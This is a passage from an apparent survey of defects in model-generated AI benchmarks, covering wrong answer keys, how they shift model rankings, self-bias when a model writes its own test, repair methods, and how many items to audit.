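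Bias is a difference in *g* that would remain however many items the builder added. Some bias favours weaker models, because a strong model rarely matches a wrong key, while a model guessing among seven options does so 14% of the time. At a defect rate of 5.5%, these matches add at most 0.8 points to the guessing model's score.

Other biases depend on the model being tested. A model may have learned the same false fact as the generator, or been trained on the answer keys. It may also favor the same kinds of answers as the generator. In the invented item about drug X, "4 days" and "one third" are both right, and a generator that favors absolute numbers will record "4 days". A model with the same preference would gain on every such item.

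The same type of defect can add either noise or bias to scores. For example, an item that refers to a missing table adds mostly noise if all the models guess, but it adds bias if one model has memorized the table.

### Ten models with and without flawed items

Balepur and colleagues tested whether flaws change rankings. They ran ten models on up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks, then ranked the models again without the items that broke two or more of their 19 writing rules. As a control, they removed the same number of items at random and averaged the results over 100 repetitions.

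The bottom four models kept their places. The top six did not:

| Model | All items | Without flawed items | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.8% (1st) | 95.8% (2nd) | 91.6% (1st) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87.4% (2nd) | 93.7% (4th) | 90.8% (3rd) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% (3rd) | 96.1% (1st) | 90.9% (2nd) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 85.8% (4th) | 95.3% (3rd) | 89.9% (4th) |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 83.2% (5th) | 91.9% (6th) | 87.2% (5th) |
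| GPT-5 Nano | 82.5% (6th) | 92.7% (5th) | 86.8% (6th) |

Spearman's rank correlation summarizes such changes. If *d* is the number of places each of *n* models moves, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)].

A Spearman's ρ of 1 means that the order is unchanged. Here two models moved two places and four moved one, so Σ*d*² is 12 and ρ is 0.927. Removing items at random gave a ρ of 0.986, and the difference was larger than chance would explain in a permutation test. Removing items that were available online, or whose options gave away the answer, did not change the order.

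Scores rose under random removal too, from 87.8% to 91.6% for GPT-5, probably because the random samples had the same mix of benchmarks as the clean set, in which the most flawed benchmarks have little weight. The change from the last column to the middle one is therefore a fairer measure of the flaws' effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.2 points and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gained 2.9, which separated two models that had been almost level.

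This is good evidence that flawed items can change the order of closely ranked models, but it doesn't measure the effect of invalid items in model-written tests. An item can break several of the 19 rules and still be valid. Only one of the 12 benchmarks, HellaSwag, was generated by a model, and all of its sampled items broke at least two rules, so the clean set contains no HellaSwag items. People wrote nearly all the remaining items, except those from SuperGPQA, which experts wrote with help from models.

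The choice of judges could also have affected the order of the models. The judges included Gemini and GPT-5 models, and both Claude models fell in the rankings. If a judge tends to flag items that confuse it, the clean set will favor models of the same family. Repeating the experiment with different judges would test this.

### The case that rankings survive

Two projects report that model-written tests rank models much as human-made ones do, whatever defects they contain. Shashidhar and colleagues tested eight models on seven subjects from MMLU and on YourBench's generated versions of the same subjects. They report a rank correlation of 1.00 between the models' average scores. The published averages don't all match the subject scores printed beside them, but averages recalculated from those subject scores do give the same order:

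| Model | MMLU | Generated version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.8% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen1 72B | 80.3% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.6% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 66.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.4% | 66.2% |
| Qwen1 7B | 62.0% | 59.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0% | 42.8% |

Part of this perfect match was easy to achieve, though it is still impressive for such a cheap test. The models span more than 30 points, from a small 2023 model to a large 2024 one, and nearly any reasonable test would put Llama 2 7B last. The models in second to fourth place are harder to rank. On MMLU, 5.8 points separate second place from fourth, but on the generated version the gap is 0.5 points, and the standard error of each average is about 0.9 points. Because the models answered the same questions, the differences between them are somewhat more certain than that, but a new set of questions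 could easily change the order of those three.

Under this formula, defects are less likely to reorder models whose scores are far apart. If neighbouring models are five points apart on sound items and 10% of the items are defective, their order can't change unless their values of *g* differ by more than 45 points. A benchmark with one broken item in ten could therefore still achieve a perfect rank correlation. If the models are only one point apart, a difference in *g* of just over nine points is enough to swap them. This is consistent with the medical audit, in which removing 125 suspect questions hardly changed the order.

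Shashidhar and colleagues report a much lower correlation, 0.30, when they compare all 56 combinations of model and subject without averaging. It is lower partly because some subjects became much harder and others easier, which reduces the correlation even if the ranking of models within each subject is correct. The best models' scores in social science fell by about 40 points, while seven of the eight models did better on the generated virology questions. Changes in the rankings within subjects also lowered the correlation. In astronomy, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B tied at 71.8% on the generated questions, although the larger model leads by 20 points on MMLU.

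On the generated social science questions, seven of the eight models scored between 46% and 52%, compared with 80% to 92% on MMLU. A large share of wrong or unanswerable items would bunch scores together far below 100%, but very difficult questions could do the same. Only a review of the answer keys would show which was the cause.

### One generator or several

Majurski and Matuszek ranked 13 models on questions that people wrote for 12 existing datasets, and again on questions that a mix of five generators wrote from the same passages. For multiple-choice questions, the rank correlation was 0.91. With 13 models, that corresponds to squared rank differences that sum to 34, as when eight models shift two places and two shift one. Balepur and colleagues treat a similar value, 0.927, as a sign that flaws distort rankings. A correlation this high may reassure a user who wants to tell good models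 from bad ones, but it is less reassuring for a user choosing among the best.

The result also depends heavily on the generator and the format. Correlations for single generators ranged from 0.25 for Llama 3.2 3B to 0.92 for Llama 4 Maverick. For open-ended questions, the five-generator mix reached only 0.61. One capable model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote multiple-choice questions so easy that every test-taker scored near 100%, leaving little difference in scores to rank them by. Majurski and Matuszek suspect that its long questions revealed too much. They had told the generators to include all the context a reader would need, so this remedy for missing references may have made the questions too easy.

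Llama 4 Maverick reworded most of the human-written questions to stand alone and added distractors. It was also the generator whose own multiple-choice questions agreed best with the human-written ones. A shared style might explain some of that agreement, but Majurski and Matuszek found little difference when two other models did the rewording.

In a further test, gpt-oss-120b used free textbooks to write questions imitating six MMLU-Pro subjects, and the rank correlation was 0.83. Nine of the 120 questions checked by hand were faulty (7.5%). The paper concludes that the method is not yet suitable for comparing the most capable models, which is a sensible limit because their scores are usually close together.

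### Scores that have to mean something

A rank correlation is unaffected if every score is 20 points too low, so it is enough for a leaderboard but not for measuring how much a model gets wrong. Majurski and Matuszek report a correlation of 0.74 between accuracy on the human and generated questions, weaker than the one for rankings. Even if this correlation were high, all the scores could still be too high or too low.

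Defects matter most when a test has a pass mark. If a health agency required 95% on a test with PubHealthBench's defect rate, and *g* were 50%, a model would need to score 97.6% on the sound items to pass. At a defect rate of 14%, the maximum score would be 93%, so even a perfect model would fail. An agency could lower the pass mark to allow for this, but it would need to know the defect rate fairly precisely. PubHealthBench's 95% interval for the defect rate, 4.1% to 7.3%, implies a maximum score between 96.4% and 98%.

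### Do wrong keys favour their author?

A model that writes a wrong answer key because it has learned something false may give the same wrong answer when it takes the test. It then gains a point that models that answer correctly lose. *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models benefit from taking tests they wrote and tried to separate the causes.

In one study, seven models each wrote a benchmark from a description of the task, without source passages. To adjust for differences in difficulty between benchmarks, the study divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models. Self-bias is this ratio on the model's own benchmark minus the same ratio on a human-made one. It averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. With the average self-bias in mathematics, a model that matched the reference average on the human-made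 test would score about 66% on its own test if the reference models averaged 60% there.

The human-made tests are a biased baseline for some models. Some models did relatively worse on all the generated benchmarks, and Yuan and colleagues attribute this to human-made questions in their training data, which had inflated their scores on the human-made tests.

To find out where self-bias comes from, they let the model supply one part of the benchmark at a time:

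| Possible cause | What the model supplied | Mathematics | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | Keys for human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | Questions that another model reworded and answered | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wording | New wording for human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Wrong keys account for 67% of the sum of the three effects in mathematics and 80% in language. That sum is larger than the self-bias that Yuan and colleagues measured directly (0.137 compared with 0.103 in mathematics), so the causes must overlap. In the test of question choice, OpenAI's o3-mini reworded and answered questions in place of people, and its errors and tendencies may have affected the result.

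The experiment probably overstates the effect of wrong keys in benchmarks built from documents. When a model supplies the key for someone else's question, the key is its own answer, so it gets the point if it repeats that answer in the test, whether or not the answer is correct. A generator with a source passage can take the key from the text, so its own factual errors affect the key less.

In the benchmarks that the seven models wrote, o3-mini judged about 88% of the keys correct. If the other 12% are wrong, a model could have a large advantage on the benchmark it wrote. For example, if it gives the same wrong answer as the key on 70% of those items and its rivals do so on 20%, it gains six percentage points over them.

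Mixing questions from several generators reduces the advantage a model has on questions it wrote, because each model then wrote only part of the test. In mathematics, mixing cut average self-bias from 0.100 to 0.022, after other changes had already lowered it slightly. Yuan and colleagues also found that scores on the mixed test agreed better with scores on the human-made test. But the mixed test still contains wrong answer keys, now from several generators, so a model that answers those questions correctly still loses points.

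PubHealthBench shows how much authorship could matter at a lower defect rate. Its generator, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 87.4% on the full benchmark, fourth of the 21 models tested. If writing the questions raised its rate of agreement with the defective keys by 20 percentage points, it gained about 1.1 points overall. Without that gain, it would have scored 86.3%, still just ahead of the fifth-place model's 86.1%. This estimate excludes any advantage from the choice or wording of the questions.

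### A reward model that agrees with wrong keys

A model can benefit from wrong keys that it did not write. Land and Bikel checked which models agreed with the keys that their audit had identified as wrong. On the preference benchmarks, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of these keys, compared with 38% for the other reward models. Most of these benchmarks use pairs of replies, so guessing would match about half the keys.

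A 40-point difference in *g* has a large effect on scores when many keys are wrong. The audit flagged 32% of the items it analysed in the hard chat section of RM-Bench. If the same difference held there and all the flags were right, it would be worth about 13 points. Some flags were wrong, so the real effect is probably smaller, but it could still be far larger than the gap between adjacent leaderboard entries.

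Land and Bikel offer two explanations. The model's developers trained it on 40 million pairs of replies from public collections that overlap with the benchmarks' sources, so it may have learned some of the keys directly. Or the developers may have tuned the training data or chosen among versions of the model in ways that suited the benchmarks. Responses alone can't distinguish these explanations, and the developers have not released the training data for this version. The model might also have learned the same faulty rule for labelling replies without seeing the test items. The other reward models showed no such pattern, so training models to score replies doesn't generally produce it.

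### Favouritism without wrong keys

Correcting every answer key would not remove all the advantage a model gets from writing a test. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, tested translation without answer keys. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three translated the texts into English, and the model that wrote each text scored its translations. Each model ranked itself first when its scores were averaged over the four languages.

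Part of the models' advantage on their own texts came from the scoring and part from the texts themselves. When a separate translation metric replaced the model as scorer, the models still tended to have an advantage, but a smaller one. Claude's fell from 0.55 to 0.09 ranking places, Gemini's from 0.26 to 0.12 and GPT-4.1's from 0.29 to 0.24. Each advantage was measured against the average of the other two models' evaluations, and those models have biases too.

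Xu and colleagues link the remaining advantage to repetitive writing. In languages that a model knows poorly, it reuses a few familiar phrases, which it translates better than its rivals do. About 22% of Gemini's texts contained heavy repetition. The advantage shrank when the researchers kept only each model's most varied texts, and it mostly disappeared when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara. Most of the benchmarks in the earlier sections are in English and have fixed answer keys, so this kind of advantage is probably smaller there. The small effect of wording in Yuan and colleagues' experiment supports that view.

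The three models were also close in quality, and favouritism, like defects, matters most when models are close. The three agreed on the order of three clearly weaker open-weight models, although GPT-4.1 ranked Qwen3 32B, which came last, somewhat lower than the others did.

RankJudge shows that a benchmark can rank most models reliably but give a misleading rank to the model that generated it. GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the original pairs of conversations, and it ranked second of 21 models at finding the flaws planted in them. When Tang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 generate a new set, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from 11th to third. The order of the other 19 models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.979, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times.

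The swap doesn't show whether keys or style caused the change. The key records the type of flaw that the generator meant to plant. If GPT-5.5 intended an evasive answer but wrote one that most readers would call disorganized, it might make the same mistake when tested and so match a doubtful key. It might also recognize its own way of writing flaws even when the key is right. Scoring the models only on pairs that people had confirmed as sound, from both generators, would help separate these explanations. If GPT-5.5 still did better on its own pairs, wrong keys could not be the reason.

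## What prevents or repairs defects?

Each kind of defect has its own causes, so a method that prevents one kind usually does little about the others. This table compares some precautions that builders can take while generating questions:

| Precaution | What it can stop | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Make the generator quote the source | Keys with no basis in the passage | Quotes that don't support the key, missing context, second right answers |
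| Calculate the key with a program | Arithmetic mistakes | Wrong or outdated inputs, ambiguous stems |
| Rewrite stems to stand alone | References to missing material | Wrong keys, second right answers |
| Calculate the distractors | Distractors that repeat the key in other words | Ambiguous stems |
| Let the generator write fewer questions | Questions that a thin passage can't answer | Faults in the questions it does write |

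### Making the generator quote its source

YourBench requires a quotation for every answer and checks it in four steps:

1. The generator returns each question and answer with one or more exact quotes from the chunk.
2. A program finds the stretch of the chunk that best matches each quote. The score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two strings, so a perfect match scores 1.
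3. The program averages the scores of all the quotes for that answer. An answer without quotes scores 0.
4. It keeps the question only if the average is above 0.85.

This check catches invented evidence, but it doesn't test whether real evidence supports the answer. In the example about drug X, a generator could give 6 days as the key and quote "Average illness fell from 12 days to 8." The quote is real, so the item passes with a perfect score. If the generator misquoted the 8 as a 6, the score would still be about 0.97, because only one character is wrong. The check also doesn't apply to distractors, so it can't detect a second right answer.

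Human reviewers judged about 85% of YourBench's filtered questions valid, so a real quote doesn't guarantee a valid question. Qwen2.5 32B was one of the better models at quoting accurately, but reviewers accepted only 81% of its questions. They accepted the largest share from o3-mini, 96%, but its questions were the least varied. Shashidhar and colleagues suggest that it asked safer, more routine questions. Choosing a generator only for its low defect rate could therefore produce a narrow test.

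They also prompt the generator to adjust the number of questions to how much the chunk contains. This should help with the quota problem, in which a model has to write a question about something the passage doesn't cover.

### Calculating the key

SynthDocBench recalculates numerical answer keys from each chart's underlying data, which test-takers never see. If the result differs from the model's answer by more than 5%, the question is corrected or dropped. That tolerance is reasonable for a value read off a chart, but it would be useless for checking a year, since 2019 and 2023 differ by only 0.2%.

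Recalculation can't detect unclear references like those in the four questions that Verma and colleagues rejected by hand. All four came from the question types that combine several pieces of evidence rather than the simpler chart-reading questions.

DRBENCHER calculates the key before the question exists:

1. The pipeline searches Wikidata for entries with suitable numbers and collects related facts up to two links away.
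2. It picks a formula that fits the entry and runs it on the recorded numbers to get the key.
3. A model turns the related facts into clues. The pipeline keeps a clue only if it matches the Wikidata record and the Wikipedia article supports it, and it needs at least three.
4. The model writes a question that describes the entry through the clues and asks for the calculation.
5. A program runs the formula again and discards the question if the result has changed, or if the text gives away the name or the answer. Another check removes questions that look ambiguous.

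Reviewers recorded five types of fault in DRBENCHER, none of which was an arithmetic mistake. A second calculation couldn't catch outdated data because it used the same recorded numbers as the first. Lee and colleagues propose running the second calculation on current figures and querying Wikidata to confirm that only one entry fits the clues. The query would help with ambiguous descriptions, but it would miss any match that Wikidata doesn't record.

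### When models rewrite flawed questions

Builders who find a flaw can ask a model to fix it. Balepur and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, whose questions were written by people. They gave three models the questions along with the writing flaws that BenchMarker had detected, and asked for corrected versions. BenchMarker then checked the results:

| Model | Two or more flaws, before | Two or more flaws, after | No flaws, after | At least one new flaw |
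|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 64% | 26% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet | 97% | 64% | 32% | 68% |
| Qwen 235B | 97% | 68% | 26% | 62% |

The rewrites helped, but most questions still had at least two flaws, and more than half gained a new one. Some of the new flaws may be false alarms. If a judge wrongly flagged 3% of flawless questions under each of the 19 rules, independently, it would find at least one flaw in 44% of them. Running the judges twice on unchanged questions would show how many "new" flaws appear by chance. Many of the rules also concern style, so these figures don't measure how often rewriting makes a valid question invalid.

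Repairing one defect can introduce another. Suppose a passage says that average illness fell from 12 days to 8, and the stem asks, "By how many days did average illness fall?" The recorded key is 6 and the distractors are 4, 8 and 12. Changing the 6 to 4 corrects the key but leaves two identical options. If a model replaces the duplicate with "a third of its original length", the item has two right answers. If someone then adds "from 12 days to 8" to make the stem clearer, a test-taker no longer needs the passage. A repaired item therefore has to go through every check again, including the ones it passed before.

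Corrections also introduced errors in a study of medical answers. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about European heart guidelines. A smaller model compared each claim with passages from the guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote any claim that the smaller model rejected, for up to three rounds. Only about half of the rejected claims were wrong. The process fully corrected 38 of 59 confirmed errors but turned 15 correct claims into wrong ones. Of the 49 genuine errors counted in the final answers, 17 (35%) came from the corrections.

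These were answers, not test items, but wrongly flagging a correct answer key could do the same harm. Confirming a defect before repairing it is therefore worthwhile, at least when the repair would change the key.

Checking an item again after each revision can also let defects through. Suppose a judge misses 40% of defects, and a model keeps rewording a defective item without fixing it. If the judge's verdicts are independent, the item has an 87% chance of passing at least one of four checks. Builders can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts and having a different judge or a person make the final check.

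### Delete, rewrite, accept or relabel

Once reviewers confirm a defect, the builder has to decide what to do with the item. The options lead to different tests:

| Choice | What the item measures afterwards | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Nothing | The test may cover some topics less |
| Rewrite it | The intended skill, if the rewrite works | It needs a full set of checks |
| Accept several keys | Whether the test-taker knows any of the right answers | Guessing gets easier |
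| Relabel it "cannot be determined" | Whether the test-taker notices the problem | The test now measures a second skill |

**Deletion** is the simplest choice, but it can change a benchmark's mix of questions because defects are rarely spread evenly. In DRBENCHER, removing the 86 faulty questions cut the share of financial questions from 29% to 26% and raised the share of geophysical ones from 21% to 24%. The change within the financial questions was probably larger. Most of those removed had wrong or outdated data, so the remaining ones are more likely to involve figures that seldom change.

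Deleting defective items can also raise scores when the models haven't improved. Suppose a test has 100 easy items, of which 5 are defective, and 100 hard ones, of which 30 are defective. A model correctly answers 90% of the sound easy items and 50% of the sound hard ones, so the average of its two scores is 70%. After deletion, 95 easy and 70 hard items remain, and the model's score on all of them together is 73%. The builder can avoid this by computing a separate average for each group or by writing new hard items to replace the deleted ones.

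Other flaws may also become more common. GoldenSwag has far fewer items with several right answers than HellaSwag, but the share of items whose options don't fit the stem grammatically rose from 68% to 79%.

**Rewriting** is best when a small addition would settle the answer. The question about converting methadone to morphine needs only the name and year of the guideline. A question about a patient's score during a long hospital stay could specify "at admission". Each rewritten question is narrower, since it tests one guideline or one moment, but it has a single answer.

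**Accepting several keys** suits items where two options are equally good and the difference between them doesn't matter. It is fairer than marking one of them wrong, but someone guessing among four options would then be right half the time. It would be a poor choice for the methadone question if the builder wanted to test whether a model uses the current guideline.

Ye and colleagues propose **relabelling** the MedCalc-Bench questions that a patient's note can't answer. They also suggest telling the models being tested that some questions have no answer, since a model may otherwise supply a number just to comply. In their own experiments, they allowed the model to answer "unknown" but told it to do so sparingly, only when key information was clearly missing and couldn't reasonably be inferred.

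The new keys mark 66 of 887 questions as impossible, so a model that always gives a number can score at most 92.6%, even if it answers every other question correctly. Builders should report scores on answerable and impossible questions separately, because a single score can't distinguish a model that calculates badly from one that never reports missing information. In a multiple-choice test, "cannot be determined" also has to appear as an option on answerable questions. If it appeared only on impossible ones, a test-taker could learn to pick it whenever it was offered.

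Correcting many keys can change scores considerably. On the same 887 questions, four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% with the original keys, and 16 to 23 points higher with the new ones. The size of the rise is less certain than its direction, because Gemini 2.5 Pro produced most of the new keys and other models may share some of its mistakes.

### Directing experts to the right items

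Automatic checks don't make expert review unnecessary, though experts can seldom read a whole benchmark. Masimov and colleagues had a model draft their 160 questions and ran automatic checks on the drafts. A physician then reviewed every question, and 40 needed a correction.

Experts with limited time do best to start with the items most likely to be defective, such as those where judges or strong models disagree with the key. Physicians reviewed the largest disagreements for Ye and colleagues and worked out most of the answers without seeing either key, which kept them from simply agreeing with one.

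Reviewers can use the number of objections to help decide which claims to review first. Masimov and colleagues ran their checker with four different ways of searching the guidelines. When all four versions rejected a claim, it was a real error 56% of the time, compared with 26% when only one did. Repeating the check also helped, since a single run caught 36% to 41% of the confirmed errors and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. The true rates are probably lower, because the confirmed errors include only those that at least one run flagged.

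Reviewing only suspicious items can't show how many defects the checks missed. To estimate how many errors their claims had after passing, Masimov and colleagues took 300 accepted claims and had a stronger model judge them again. It disagreed with 11. A physician then reviewed those 11 and a random 89 of the other 289, without seeing the models' verdicts:

| Group | Claims in the group | Reviewed | Wrong |
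|---|---|---|---|
| Second judge disagreed | 11 | 11 | 3 (27.3%) |
| Second judge agreed | 289 | 89 | 2 (2.2%) |

Disagreement was a useful warning sign, since those claims were about twelve times as likely to be wrong. But simply dividing the five errors by the 100 claims reviewed would overstate the error rate, because the sample contains too many disputed claims. The correct estimate weights each group by its real size:

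(11 / 300) × 27.3% + (289 / 300) × 2.2% ≈ 3.2%.

The 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 6.7%, which is wide because the estimate depends on only five errors.

A benchmark builder can use the same method. Suppose strong models disagree with the key on 150 of 2,000 items. Experts review all 150 and find 60 defects, then review a random 150 of the other 1,850 and find three. Three in 150 is 2%, so about 37 of the 1,850 are probably defective, and the whole benchmark has about 97 defects. Repairing the 63 the experts found would leave roughly 34. The estimate of 37 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 13 to 106.

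Ye and colleagues had no such random sample, so to estimate the average error of the original keys across the whole test, they assumed that all 761 keys they hadn't flagged were right. They meant this to favor the original benchmark, but the Gemini runs hadn't agreed on an answer to 160 of those questions. A physician's review of even 50 or 100 unflagged questions would have given some evidence about the unflagged keys.

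### How many items to check

Finding no defects in a random sample doesn't mean that there are none. If the true defect rate is *r*, the chance that *n* random items are all sound is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*r* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

For *n* = 100, this gives 2.95%, or about 3%. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of items checked.

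| Items checked, with no defects found | Defect rate that is still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If a sample of 100 items from a 10,000-item benchmark has no defects, the full benchmark could still contain nearly 300. The uncertainty is greater for individual topics. If the sample covers ten topics equally, it includes only ten items per topic, and one of those topics could have a defect rate of 26%.

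The formula assumes that reviewers notice every defect. If they notice only 70%, finding no defects in a sample of 100 is still consistent with a defect rate of about 4.2%. Using reviewers who know the subject and answer each item before seeing the key may therefore help more than enlarging the sample.

A benchmark builder needs to check more items to measure the defect rate than to show that it is low. If about 5% of items are defective, the builder needs to check roughly 450 to estimate the rate within two percentage points, and about 1,800 to estimate it within one.

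### What to publish

Balepur and colleagues surveyed 39 multiple-choice datasets and found that 23% reported no quality control at all. When a dataset does report it, a single figure such as "95% valid" isn't very informative. A builder should give the number of items at each stage, the defects found there, and who or what looked for them. Defects should be counted by type because a wrong key and a slightly vague stem affect scores differently. An item with two defects should appear in both counts.

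The report should also describe how the builder chose the sample and give an uncertainty interval for each rate. Unlike a rate from a random sample, a rate from items chosen because they looked suspicious mainly reflects how they were selected, not the benchmark as a whole.

It is best to publish the raw counts behind reviewers' agreement, because different statistics can give very different impressions. YourBench's reviewers had a Gwet's AC1 of 0.71, which the paper calls substantial agreement. When most items are valid, AC1 assumes much less chance agreement than Cohen's kappa does. The same reviews would give a kappa of only about 0.15 if 85% of the individual ratings were "valid", or about 0.38 if 80% were. Neither statistic is wrong, but a reader who sees only one can't compare the reviewers with those of another project. Lee and colleagues published their low agreement score with a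 breakdown of the disagreements, which makes their 24% defect rate easier to judge.

Every item also needs a permanent identifier, and every release needs a version number and a list of changes. MedCalc-Bench illustrates the problems that arise without these records. Its developers released several updates with only brief notes, and Ye and colleagues estimate that version 1.2 replaced about 70% of the test questions and their annotations. When they ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on both versions, it scored 62.6% on the original and 80.5% on version 1.2. Corrected keys and easier questions may each explain part of the gap. Anthropic had published a score of 54.4% for the same model without naming the version, and Ye and colleagues could only infer from their own results that it was probably the original.

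Identifiers are most useful when they also record the source of each item. If a guideline changes, the builder can then find every question based on it and correct the keys. Anyone who saved their models' answers by item can recalculate the old scores without running the models again.
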